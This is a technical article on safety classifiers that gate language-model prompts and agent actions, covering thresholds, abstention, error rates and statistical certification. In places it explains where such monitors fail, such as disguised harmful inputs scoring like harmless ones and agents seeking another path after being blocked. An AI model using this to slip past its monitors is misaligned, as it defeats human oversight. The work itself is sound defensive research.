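# Safety classifiers near the decision threshold: forced answers compared with certified abstention

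## Safety classifiers, thresholds and the option to abstain

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether allowing a piece of text or a proposed action would cause harm. AI developers use these classifiers to check users' prompts to a language model, the model's output and, increasingly, the actions of agents, which are language models that send email, run commands or move money through software tools. The classifier gives each case a numerical score, which is higher for cases more likely to be harmful. The threshold is the score at which the decision changes from "allow" to "block". If the system holds each case until the decision is made, the classifier works as a gate.

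*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a preprint on the theory of such gates, defines a gate as a function that takes the actions already carried out, the newly proposed action and the scores, and returns a decision before the action takes effect. The timing matters because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments under a few rules. One rule caps the total that the assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day, and a simple counter can enforce it exactly. Another forbids sending personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Whether a message contains personal data depends on its meaning, which only a fallible judge can assess, so a gate needs scores and thresholds for rules of this sort.

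Such gates are in everyday use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model classifier replaces the person who would otherwise approve risky commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that this mode is the default for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

### One payment at three gates

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026), a preprint on agents that act on data returned by their tools, gives an example in which an agent proposes to approve a payment. The record before the gate gives a risk score of 0.46 and names a credit check as its source. The limit for scores from credit checks is 0.60.

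A point classifier uses a single score for the observed input to allow or block it, without accounting for uncertainty or having the option to abstain. With a score of 0.46 and a threshold of 0.60, it allows the payment. It would also allow the payment at a score of 0.05 or 0.59.

The second gate may abstain, which means it passes the case to a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a slower and stronger check, instead of deciding. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 assigned a penalty to abstaining and derived the best rule given that penalty. The paper's own method replaces the single cutoff with an interval with centre *c* and half-width *d*. Scores below *c* − *d* get one label, scores above *c* + *d* get the other, and scores in between get no decision. With a centre of 0.60 and a half-width of 0.15, for example,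 the undecided band runs from 0.45 to 0.75, so the payment at 0.46 goes to review. With a half-width of 0.10, it would have gone through.

The gate that Delattre and colleagues propose reaches the same result differently. It checks the observed record and every record that could plausibly be the true one. The source label may be out of date, in which case the score could have come from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.52. The score itself may also have drifted by as much as 0.10, so the true score could be 0.56. That score would pass the credit-check limit but fail the sanctions limit, so the gate withholds approval and sends the payment to review. Both errors must be present for this payment to be unsafe, because a score of 0.56 is acceptable under the credit-check limit and the recorded score is acceptable under either limit.

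The payment may still have been harmless, in which case a customer waited and a reviewer spent time unnecessarily. But the abstaining gates avoid forcing an answer when harmful and harmless cases look alike.

### Counting the errors

A false allow is a harmful case that the gate allows, and a false block is a harmless case that it blocks. The false-allow rate, which Ray calls the miss rate, is the share of harmful cases that the gate allows. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a preprint on gates that check an agent's finished work, calls for the rates of both errors. Both are needed because a gate that rejects everything has no false accepts but is worthless.

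Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-allow rate of 17% on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, or about nine actions, and a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by the company's own staff. We cannot use these rates alone to calculate how many of the actions that auto mode allows in ordinary work are dangerous, because they come from separate sets of cases and neither set shows how common dangerous actions are.

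Suppose two gates each receive the same 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. The first is a point classifier. The second uses the same scores but abstains when a score falls in a band around the threshold.

| Outcome | Point classifier: harmful | Point classifier: harmless | Abstaining gate: harmful | Abstaining gate: harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow | 10 | 9,801 | 2 | 9,300 |
| Abstain | – | – | 28 | 570 |
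| Block | 90 | 99 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 |

The point classifier allows 10 of the 100 harmful cases, a false-allow rate of 10%. It allows 9,811 cases in all, so the harmful share of allows is about 0.1%. The two rates differ about a hundredfold because they divide the same ten mistakes by different totals.

The false-allow rate and the harmful share of allows also behave differently when the traffic changes. If harmful cases become ten times as common, at 1,000 in 10,000, and the classifier stays the same, the false-allow rate remains 10%. But the harmful share of allows rises to about 1.1%, because the gate now allows 100 harmful cases and 8,910 harmless ones. A guarantee about the harmful share can therefore fail when harm becomes more common, even if the classifier is no worse than before.

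A trivial gate can score well on either measure. At the original mix, a gate that allows everything has a harmful share of allows of exactly 1%, so it would satisfy a promise of "at most 1%" without stopping anything. A gate that blocks everything has a false-allow rate of zero. Readers therefore need to know the denominator of an error rate before they can judge it.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a preprint that audits models which return a probability for each of several options, Brom (2026) studies a guarantee about accuracy among the cases that a gate decides alone. Brom points out that such a guarantee bounds the share of acceptances that are errors, not the share of bad cases that get accepted. Delattre and colleagues use "certified false-allow rate" to mean unsafe allows divided by all certified allows. Despite its name, this rate is the harmful share of allows, so it is not comparable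 to Anthropic's 17%.

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides itself. The point classifier has 100% coverage. The abstaining gate leaves 598 cases undecided, which reduces coverage to about 94% and lowers the false-allow rate from 10% to 2%.

Whether that is a real gain depends on what happens to the 28 harmful cases in the undecided pile. If reviewers approve a quarter of them, the system allows 7 more harmful cases, for a total of 9, which is hardly better than the original 10. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which users approve by reflex because the prompts keep coming, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of those commands may well have been fine, but a fallback that approves nearly everything cannot remove many errors, and a false-allow rate for the gate alone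 omits the fallback's mistakes.

### Two meanings of "point estimate"

A certificate is a proved bound on an error, valid under stated assumptions. Ray adds that "certified" does not mean safe in every sense. The literature on gates describes two kinds of certificate. They address different objections, though both objections could be phrased as "the gate relies on a point estimate".

One complaint about the point classifier is that it treats its input as exact. It used a score of 0.46 from a credit check without allowing for error in the record. A neighbourhood certificate addresses this by proving that the decision stays correct for every input within a declared distance of the observed one. In the payment example, that distance covers one wrong label and a drift of 0.10. The proof applies only if the true record lies within that distance, so it does not apply if the score is really 0.80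 because the data are hours old. If the rule was learned from examples, the proof shows only that the learned classifier's answer is stable, and that answer may still be wrong.

The other complaint concerns how a threshold such as 0.60 is chosen. A common method is to take a calibration set of labelled cases kept out of training and pick the most permissive threshold whose measured error meets the target. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a preprint on models that answer questions about medical images, calls this estimated threshold a "plug-in threshold" and notes that it carries no guarantee. The measured error can differ from the true error because of sampling error. In Brom's example, with 500 accepted cases and a true accuracy of 99%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, which is large compared with an error rate of 1%. Searching for the most permissive threshold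 adds to the problem because the search stops as soon as the measured error meets the target, so the true error is close to the target but may be on either side of it. Brom estimates that the threshold meets the target on new data about half the time, but calls the argument heuristic rather than a theorem.

The remedy here is a statistical certificate, which a threshold receives only if the calibration set supports the target with a margin for sampling error. The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases resemble the cases the gate will handle. It is also typically marginal, which means it holds on average over a population but not necessarily for each kind of case. A gate could meet its overall target and still do badly on, say, payments in one currency. A certified gate may also not be useful, since Ray notes that calibration can end in a threshold that blocks everything.

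A gate could have either certificate without the other, but neither replaces the other, so one could want both. Suppose the limit of 0.60 came with a valid statistical certificate. The certified error rate would include errors on payments with outdated labels, provided the calibration set contained such payments as often as real traffic does, but this particular payment would still go through. The neighbourhood certificate protects this payment but does not show how many harmful payments the gate allows over a year.

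### Gates with two outcomes and gates with more

Some systems treat abstaining as a separate outcome. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model), describes a gate that can allow, block or defer an input. A language model then rules on the deferred inputs. *CATWAY* (2026), a preprint about robots, lists similar designs for software agents, including one that executes, asks or refuses and another that authorises, escalates or denies. *MAS-Guard* (2026) has two outcomes between allowing and blocking an action. It can pause the action until the user confirms it, or let it proceed while advising the agent how to correct its course.

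Other systems respond to different cases in the same way. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer. It can label an action allowed, unrelated or unsafe, but the last two labels both stop the action and return feedback to the agent, which may then propose something else. Delattre and colleagues give their gate a yes-or-no output, where "no" covers both a payment plainly over the limit and one that is too close to call, like the payment at 0.46. Auto mode also either allows or blocks an action. After a block, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer path, and a person is brought in only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session.

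The word "review" has no fixed meaning. *Transaction risk prevention*, documentation from the payments company Stripe, shows a payment with a risk score of 68, rated "elevated" and placed in a queue for manual review. Stripe allows payments at that level by default. A gate that lets a case through and then sends it to review has not abstained in the sense that matters for safety.

Coverage figures are hard to compare because papers define coverage differently. Lan and colleagues count both allowed and blocked cases, and report that their gates missed no more than 1% of attacks only when they decided roughly 7 to 8% of cases automatically and sent the rest to the reviewing model. *CorrectGuard* (2026), a preprint on estimating when a guard model's verdict is right, also counts accepted verdicts of either kind. It finds that about 36% of one guard's verdicts could be accepted without review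 if up to 10% of those accepted may be wrong. Delattre and colleagues instead report the share of thoroughly safe cases that the gate allows, which excludes harmful and borderline cases from the denominator.

Different ways of counting coverage can give very different figures. Attacks make up 88.2% of the test inputs that Lan and colleagues used. A perfect gate would decide every case in that set, so its coverage would be 100%. Counting only the inputs it allowed would give 11.8%, while counting the share of safe inputs it allowed would give 100%.

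The arguments for letting a gate abstain draw on mathematics and on several kinds of measurement. Researchers use decision theory to work out which errors abstention can remove, and statistics to work out what a calibration set can prove about the errors that remain. They test guard models to find where on the score scale their mistakes fall. In calibration trials, they set thresholds many times and count how often the error rate on new cases exceeds the promised rate. In controlled experiments, they run the same records through gates that check one input and gates that check its neighbourhood. Studies of gates in use include human reviewers, agents that respond to being blocked, and attackers. Most of the measurements date from 2026 and come from preprints.

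## Decision theory: errors near the threshold and what abstention removes

Suppose a gate has the exact probability *p* that allowing a case would cause harm. Real classifiers only estimate *p*, but the ideal gate is worth studying first because it also makes errors, and inaccurate scores don't cause those errors.

### The cost of a forced answer

Suppose a false allow has a loss of 100, a false block 10, an abstention 1 and a correct decision 0. If a case should be blocked with probability *p*, allowing it has an expected loss of 100*p* and blocking it has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*). A gate that must answer should pick the option with the lower expected loss. The two losses are equal when 100*p* = 10(1 − *p*), so the forced threshold is *p* = 10/110, or about 9.1%.

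| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 9.95 | 1 | Allow |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 1 | Abstain |
| 9.1% | 9.1 | 9.1 | 1 | Abstain |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 1 | Abstain |
| 95% | 95 | 0.5 | 1 | Block |

The expected loss from the best forced answer is 0 at *p* = 0, rises to a maximum of 9.1 at the threshold, and falls back to 0 at *p* = 1. Abstaining at the threshold reduces this loss to 1. Farther from the threshold, the reduction shrinks, and eventually abstaining becomes worse than answering.

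Chow's rule adds abstention to the same comparison. Allowing has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 100*p* is below 1, so the gate allows when *p* is below 1%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 10(1 − *p*) is below 1, so the gate blocks when *p* is above 90%. It abstains in between. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019), Chow published the optimal rule in 1957, before the better-known 1970 paper. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a form of the rule that covers any set of losses, in which the classifier finds the forced answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is greater than the loss from abstaining.

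The review band is wide, from 1% to 90%, because the loss from a review is only a tenth of the loss from a false block. A case that is 85% likely to be harmful still goes to review, although many people would block it, because blocking has an expected loss of 1.5, compared with 1 for the review. If the loss from a review were higher, the band would narrow and then disappear.

Let *a* be the loss from a false allow, *b* the loss from a false block, *r* the loss from abstaining, and *p* the probability that the request should be blocked. The gate allows when *p* is below *r*/*a* and blocks when *p* is above 1 − *r*/*b*. It abstains between these points only if *r* is less than *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is the highest expected loss that the best forced answer can have. In this example the limit is 1,000/110, or about 9.1, so a review with a loss of 10 is never justified. If both errors have a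 loss of 1, the limit is 1/2. This is why *Active Learning for Binary Classification with Abstention* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) only considers abstention losses below 1/2.

A gate can apply the rule without knowing the exact value of *p*, because it only needs to determine whether *p* is below 1% or above 90%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this to reconstruct Chow's rule from ordinary binary classifiers, each trained with unequal penalties for its two types of error.

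### Where the false allows fall

Now suppose the classifier uses a score instead of the exact probability. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 3 for harmful ones, and the two classes are equally common. A point classifier with its threshold at 1.5, halfway between the means, makes as few errors as any forced rule can. It allows 6.7% of harmful cases and blocks 6.7% of harmless ones.

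About 66% of those false allows score between 1.0 and 1.5, although only about 7% of all traffic does. They are concentrated there because harmful cases thin out quickly as the score drops, by more than half between 1.5 and 1.0 and by about two-thirds between 1.0 and 0.5. The probability of harm falls from 50% at a score of 1.5 to 18% at 1.0 and 1% at 0. A gate that abstained between 1.0 and 1.5 and otherwise decided as before would cut its false-allow rate to 2.3%. Its reviewers would see about two harmless cases for every harmful one.

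Suppose the operator wants a false-allow rate of 1%. Lowering a single threshold to 0.67 achieves this, but the gate then blocks 25% of harmless cases. A gate that allows below 0.67, blocks above 2.33 and abstains in between makes each error at a rate of 1% and leaves 24% of cases undecided. Both gates allow the same cases and differ only for scores between 0.67 and 2.33, which the first gate blocks and the second leaves undecided.

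Errors concentrate near the threshold only if hardly any harmful case gets a very low score. Suppose instead that 2% of harmful cases score just like harmless ones, perhaps because an attacker has phrased a request the way a chemistry student would. At a threshold of 1.5, the false-allow rate rises only from 6.7% to 8.4%. But at a threshold of 0.67, the disguised cases alone produce a false-allow rate of 1.5%, which is above the 1% target. To meet that target, the threshold has to drop to about −0.1, where the gate allows only about 45% of harmless cases.

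Roughly nine in ten of the remaining false allows are disguised cases. Their low scores are distributed in the same way as those of harmless cases, so any band of these scores catches the same proportion of both. To keep both error rates within the same 1% limit as before, the gate would have to leave about 40% of cases undecided instead of 24%.

### The fewest false blocks for a given false-allow rate

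The Neyman-Pearson frontier gives the smallest possible false-block rate for each false-allow rate. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best forced rule blocks the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more common an observation is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. If the ratio always rises with the score, a threshold on the score blocks the same cases. The bell curves meet this condition, with or without disguised cases.

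| False-allow rate | Fewest false blocks, no disguised cases | Fewest false blocks, 2% of harmful cases disguised |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 9% | 12% |
| 2% | 17% | 31% |
| 1% | 25% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 95% |

Ray applies the lemma to gates and concludes that no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can get below the frontier. Richer information can lower the frontier, though not necessarily at the false-allow rate the operator cares about. The result assumes that the gate's decisions do not change which cases arrive later, and agents that respond to being blocked break this assumption.

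The table also shows why a single summary of a classifier's quality can mislead. A popular summary is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Disguised cases lower it only from 0.983 to 0.973, but they more than double the false blocks at a false-allow rate of 1%. Ray argues for stating a concrete target instead, such as at most 10% false blocks at a false-allow rate of 5%. The false-block rate is then 8.8% without disguised cases, which meets the target, and 12.2% with them, which misses it.

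### Overlap, errors in the score and misplaced thresholds

A false allow can have several causes, and abstention is not the right fix for all of them. A misplaced threshold is the easiest to correct. If a false allow is ten times as bad as a false block, 1.5 is the wrong place to divide the two bell curves because it weights both errors equally. The average loss there is 3.67 per case. Lowering the threshold to 0.73, the score at which the probability of harm is 9.1%, reduces the loss to 1.74 with the same classifier.

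A threshold can also become wrong when the traffic changes. If harm makes up 1% of cases instead of half, a score of 1.5 means a 1% chance of harm instead of 50%. The forced threshold that minimizes expected loss rises to 2.26, where the gate allows 23% of harmful cases. This threshold is optimal for the assigned losses because harmless cases now outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so false blocks count for more in the total. An operator who finds the result unacceptable has probably set the loss for a false allow too low. The operator can instead cap the false-allow rate directly and accept however many false blocks the frontier gives.

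With harmful and harmless cases again equally common and the threshold at 0.73, the remaining average loss of 1.74 arises because some harmful and harmless cases have the same scores. Changing the forced answers cannot remove it. Chow's rule allows cases scoring below −0.03, blocks those above 2.23, and sends the rest to review, which lowers the average loss to 0.48. Reviewing 36% of the cases accounts for about three-quarters of that loss.

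Overlap depends on what information the classifier receives. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls by agents. The calls in each pair had identical text and differed only in whether the instruction behind them came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A judge given only the action cannot tell the two calls apart, so it ranks the pairs correctly half the time. When Ray also gave the judges the source of the instruction, most of the overlap disappeared for a 7-billion-parameter model, which gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and stayed at 50% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which means the extra information removed none of the smallest model's overlap.

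Errors in the score can be mild or serious. In the mild form, the score ranks cases correctly but its numerical values are wrong. For example, a classifier might report a 0.9% chance of harm for cases where the true chance is 5%. The frontier depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't change, and a better threshold solves the problem. But anyone who uses the reported numbers in Chow's rule will allow those cases as if their expected cost were 0.9, when it is actually 5. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that the rule is not appropriate when a model has estimated its confidence from data. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says the probabilities can't be known exactly in practice. It describes an alternative that sets the two cut-offs by finding the pair of points on the ROC curve with the lowest total cost. This is equivalent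 to Chow's rule in theory, but the paper reports that it has performed better on real data.

The problem is serious when the scores rank inputs wrongly. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score in the bell-curve example raises the lowest error rate of any forced rule from 6.7% to 14%. At a false-allow rate of 1%, the false-block rate rises from 25% to 58%. Abstention can still help, but a better classifier would help more.

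If the confidence ranking has a systematic error, abstaining on less confident cases can lower accuracy on the rest. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), a preprint on recommenders and other systems that rank options, proves that each increase in the confidence required to act improves accuracy exactly when there are no "inversion zones". These are ranges of confidence where the system is right more often than it is on all the cases above that range taken together.

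Suppose a gate's 1,000 lowest-scoring cases include 20 harmful ones, because the classifier gives some kind of attack exceptionally low scores, and the next 4,000 include 8. If the gate allows all 5,000, the harmful share of allows is 0.56%. If a stricter gate allows only the lowest 1,000, the share is 2%. The stricter gate makes fewer false allows, 20 instead of 28, so its false-allow rate is lower, but it would look worse to anyone who relied on the harmful share.

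Doku found such reversals in film ratings when the test data came from a later period than the training data. A confidence signal based on the number of past observations produced three reversals, no fewer than abstaining at random. Signals that accounted for recency or for disagreement between models produced only one or two. The proof also applies to safety classifiers, though the counts from film ratings do not. An operator can check a gate for inversion zones on labelled data before relying on its confidence.

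### Coverage, risk and a fixed review budget

Chow's rule requires operators to assign a loss to abstaining, which they often can't do. Franc and colleagues point to applications where the losses from errors and from abstaining come in different physical units. For a safety gate, the units might be leaked records and minutes of a reviewer's time. Operators can instead fix the error rate among decided cases and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that the solutions to these two problems and Chow's differ only in the cut-off they use. In all three, the classifier should rank cases by the expected loss of its best forced answer and decide the ones below the cut-off.

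The risk-coverage curve shows the available trade-offs by plotting the error rate among decided cases against coverage. For the two bell curves without disguised cases, and with both errors weighted equally, it runs through these points:

| Cases left undecided | Undecided scores | Errors among decided cases | False-allow rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | none | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 1.12 to 1.88 | 3.4% | 3.0% |
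| 20% | 0.79 to 2.21 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 0.51 to 2.49 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.00 to 3.00 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Each of the first three steps of 10% roughly halves the errors among decided cases. The false-allow rate is lower than the error rate in the same row because its denominator includes all harmful cases, even the undecided ones.

Wei and colleagues recommend the area under this curve as a routine measure for comparing classifiers. It equals the average error rate as coverage varies from 0 to 1. The curve counts false allows and false blocks together, so a safety gate that allows everything scores very well when harm is rare. Evaluations of safety gates therefore need to report the false-allow rate alongside the curve.

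A target for the average error rate also permits individual decisions with a much higher chance of error. To bring errors among decided cases down to 1% in the bell-curve example, a gate has to leave undecided the roughly 28% of cases that score from 0.55 to 2.45. A case that scores just under 0.55 has a 5.5% chance of being harmful, and the gate allows it. The many safer cases below it keep the average at 1%. Franc and colleagues prove that, in general, the cut-off for a single case is never lower than the target for the average.

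Fixing the coverage makes sense when reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases in a day. Shekhar and colleagues call this the bounded-rate setting. If the two errors are equally bad, the best policy is to abstain where *p* is closest to 1/2, widening the band until the abstention budget is used up. Unlike in Chow's setting, the width isn't known beforehand, so the operator has to estimate it from traffic. Unlabelled traffic is enough, because the width depends only on how many cases fall inside the band. When scores take only a few values, some cases may sit exactly on the band's edges. If 8% of cases lie inside the band, another 4% sit on its edges and the budget is 10%, Shekhar and colleagues have the gate abstain on a random half of the tied cases.

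When errors carry different losses, the review budget should go to the cases where a forced answer has the highest expected loss. With losses of 100 and 10, those cases are near *p* = 9.1%, so a review budget of 10% should cover scores from about 0.62 to 1.27. The remaining errors then produce an average loss of 0.94 per case, compared with 1.74 for the best forced gate. Using the same budget around *p* = 1/2, on scores from 1.12 to 1.88, reduces the average loss only to 1.67.

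Wei and colleagues prove that an interval centred on *p* = 1/2 is optimal when both errors are weighted equally and *p* rises symmetrically around the centre. They note that raw risk scores seldom have this symmetry, and advise estimating both the centre and the width from data.

### Errors below those of the best forced classifier

The best forced classifier is called the Bayes classifier. Its error rate, 6.7% in the bell-curve example, is the lowest possible for any classifier that must answer every case from the same information. The preprint *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) works out how far below this rate a classifier can go if it leaves some cases undecided.

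Their first theorem describes the best rule for a fixed share *γ* of undecided cases. The rule abstains where the two classes are closest to equally likely, and decides elsewhere as the Bayes classifier would. The resulting error rate is the total probability of the less likely class over all decided cases, divided by 1 − *γ*. As *γ* grows, this rate changes continuously and never rises. So for any target error rate between the Bayes error and some lowest limit, there is a smallest *γ* that reaches it. In the bell-curve example, the smallest *γ* that reaches a 1% error rate is 28%.

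The limit is zero if some cases are arbitrarily close to certain, meaning that for any positive number, however small, the less likely class has a probability below that number in a positive share of cases. Ndaoud and colleagues add that if the classifier is to give both answers, each class needs such near-certain cases.

Near-certain blocks do not make a safety gate's allows any safer. When 2% of harmful cases score like harmless ones and the classes are equally common, the probability of harm is at least about 2% at every score, so no amount of abstention can bring the harmful share of allows below that. With the costs of 100, 10 and 1, Chow's rule would never allow anything, because the expected cost of allowing always exceeds that of a review. The gate can still achieve a false-allow rate of 1%, but only by blocking or abstaining on most harmless cases. If harm were rarer, the minimum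 harmful share of allows would be much lower.

How much abstention a target error rate requires depends heavily on how well the score separates the classes. Ndaoud and colleagues study two equally common classes with bell-curve scores as the target shrinks towards zero. They find an abrupt change when the distance between the class means is half the distance a forced classifier would need to just meet the target. If the means are farther apart than that, the share of undecided cases also shrinks towards zero. If they are closer, it approaches 100%.

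The result concerns the limit, but the same pattern appears at ordinary separations. With means 6 standard deviations apart, a forced classifier errs on 0.135% of cases, and leaving 1.1% undecided lowers the error rate among the rest to 0.01%. With means only 1 standard deviation apart, reaching a 1% error rate among decided cases requires leaving all but about one case in 20,000 undecided. Abstention is most useful between these extremes, where the forced classifier misses the target error rate by a moderate amount.

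The preprint also considers separate targets for the two errors. A forced classifier has one threshold, so fixing one error rate determines the other, as when a false-allow rate of 1% came with 25% false blocks. Two thresholds can keep both rates low if the undecided band between them is wide enough. Ndaoud and colleagues caution that the band must be well placed, and that arbitrary extra abstention does not necessarily lower a given classifier's errors.

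One test of the method used data about COMPAS, a US tool for assessing whether defendants are likely to reoffend. The data cover 6,172 defendants, of whom 2,990 reoffended by the study's definition. With a target of 5% for both errors, the method left about 98% of defendants undecided and still missed both targets. On test data, it wrongly flagged 9.6% of the decided defendants with no recorded reoffence and wrongly cleared 12.1% of the decided defendants who had reoffended. The method uses estimated thresholds, which are especially unreliable when so few cases are decided.

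The 12.1% counts only decided cases in its denominator, whereas a false-allow rate usually includes undecided ones too. If both classes went undecided equally often, the wrongly cleared defendants would make up only about 0.2% of all who reoffended. That rate is well within the method's target, while 12.1% is more than twice the target. Under either measure, the classifier is not very useful because it decides only 2% of cases.

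### Whether abstention is only a stricter threshold

Some gates that abstain are equivalent to a stricter threshold. One example is the gate that allows below 0.67, blocks above 2.33 and abstains in between. If nobody ever looks at the undecided cases, they never go through, and the gate behaves exactly like a single threshold at 0.67. It allows 1% of harmful cases and stops 25% of harmless ones. Reporting the false-block rate as 1% would leave out the 24% of harmless cases on which the gate abstains. Ray's theorem applies in full to such a gate, so the gate cannot beat the frontier.

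Approval fatigue has the opposite effect. If reviewers approve everything, the gate behaves like a single threshold at 2.33 and allows 25% of harmful cases, almost four times as many as the plain point classifier at 1.5.

The objection fails when the fallback can tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Suppose reviewers get 10% of the undecided cases wrong in each class. The whole system then allows 3.4% of harmful cases and blocks 3.4% of harmless ones. A single threshold with the same false-allow rate would block 12% of harmless cases. The system therefore does better than the frontier for the score. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the reviewers have information that the score lacks, which they might get by phoning the customer about a payment, for example.

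The choice of fallback therefore matters as much as the width of the band. A second model that reads the same text may correct mistakes in the first model's score, but it cannot separate cases that the text leaves ambiguous. Ray discusses human escalation only briefly, treating the human as an oracle that rules on blocked actions, and offers no separate theorem for it.

If the point classifier at 1.5 had to answer the cases between 0.67 and 2.33 itself, it would get about 24% of them wrong. Reviewers can therefore be fairly error-prone on these cases and still improve on the classifier, but if their error rate is higher than its own, they make the system worse and also take up time.

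Reviewers' mistakes also change Chow's rule, which counted only a loss of 1 for each abstention. If reviewers are wrong about 10% of cases in each class, the expected loss from abstaining is 1 for the review, plus a tenth of 100*p* for the harmful cases they approve and a tenth of 10(1 − *p*) for the harmless ones they refuse, or 2 + 9*p* in total. Minimizing expected loss now means allowing cases with less than a 2.2% chance of harm, blocking those above 42%, and abstaining in between. The case with an 85% chance of harm, which the original rule sent to review, would now be blocked.

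## Statistical theory: how a false-allow rate is certified from data

The calculations so far assumed that the operator knows how the scores of harmful and harmless cases are distributed. In practice, the operator has only a calibration set and must use it to infer how many harmful cases a threshold will let through. The margin for sampling error largely determines how many harmful cases the operator must collect.

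### Certifying one threshold

Suppose the operator fixes the threshold before looking at the calibration set. Only the harmful cases in the set are relevant to the false-allow rate. Suppose there are *n* of them, drawn independently from the same source as the harmful cases the gate will later receive, and the gate allows *k*. If the threshold's true false-allow rate is *r*, then *k* has the same distribution as the number of heads in *n* independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *r*.

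In this section, *a* is the highest false-allow rate the operator will accept, and *d* is the chance the operator will tolerate of certifying a threshold that is worse than that. A threshold with a true rate of exactly *a* produces *k* or fewer false allows with probability

Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *a*ⁱ · (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*.

The operator certifies the threshold if this sum is at most *d*. A threshold whose true rate is above *a* then passes with probability at most *d*. This is the exact binomial test. The corresponding upper limit on *r*, the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of *a* at which the sum equals *d*.

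When the gate makes no false allows on the calibration set, only the first term is left and the condition becomes (1 − *a*)ⁿ ≤ *d*. At 95% confidence, *d* is 5%. For a target of 5%, 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%, so the operator needs 59 harmful cases. For a target of 1%, the same calculation gives 299. Every false allow on the calibration set raises the requirement:

| Target | No false allows | 1 | 2 | 5 |
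|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 208 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,049 |

A measured rate can therefore be well under the target and still not certify it. Two false allows in 500 harmful cases give a measured rate of 0.4%, but the 95% upper limit is about 1.25%. If Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions are treated as a random sample, the roughly nine false allows among them put auto mode's false-allow rate below about 28% with 95% confidence. With no false allows in the 52 actions, the upper limit would still have been 5.6%.

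The bound holds regardless of the classifier's quality, a property that *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes for this kind of control. With a bad classifier, the certified threshold is so low that the gate allows few harmless cases.

### Searching for a threshold

Operators usually choose among many thresholds, and perhaps several classifiers, to find the one that allows the most harmless cases. Suppose 20 classifiers all have actual false-allow rates just above 5%, and the operator tests each on a separate set of 59 harmful cases. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by allowing none of its 59 cases, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. If all 20 are tested on the same 59 cases, the chance is lower to the extent that they wrongly allow the same cases, but it can still be far above 5%.

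*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search as multiple hypothesis testing. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target, using a p-value computed from the calibration set. For a yes-or-no error, this p-value is the binomial sum above. A correction for multiple testing then ensures that, with probability at least 1 − *d*, every threshold that passes has an error rate no higher than the target. The operator can pick any threshold that passes, even by comparing false blocks on the same data.

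The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides *d* by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, so certifying a 1% false-allow rate takes 597 harmful cases with no false allows, instead of 299. With 1,000 candidates, it takes 986. The requirement grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it is larger than necessary when neighbouring thresholds give nearly identical decisions.

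Testing in a fixed order avoids the division. The operator tests the thresholds from strictest to most permissive, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most *d*. The operator must choose the order without looking at the calibration data. This is easy for the false-allow rate, because a more permissive threshold never allows fewer harmful cases.

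In that case the operator can set the threshold by counting. With 1,049 harmful calibration cases and a 1% target, the binomial test permits up to five false allows, so the operator sorts the harmful scores and puts the threshold at the sixth lowest. The full 95% guarantee holds even though the operator used the calibration data to choose the threshold. A threshold based only on the estimated false-allow rate would permit ten, since 10 in 1,049 is just under 1%.

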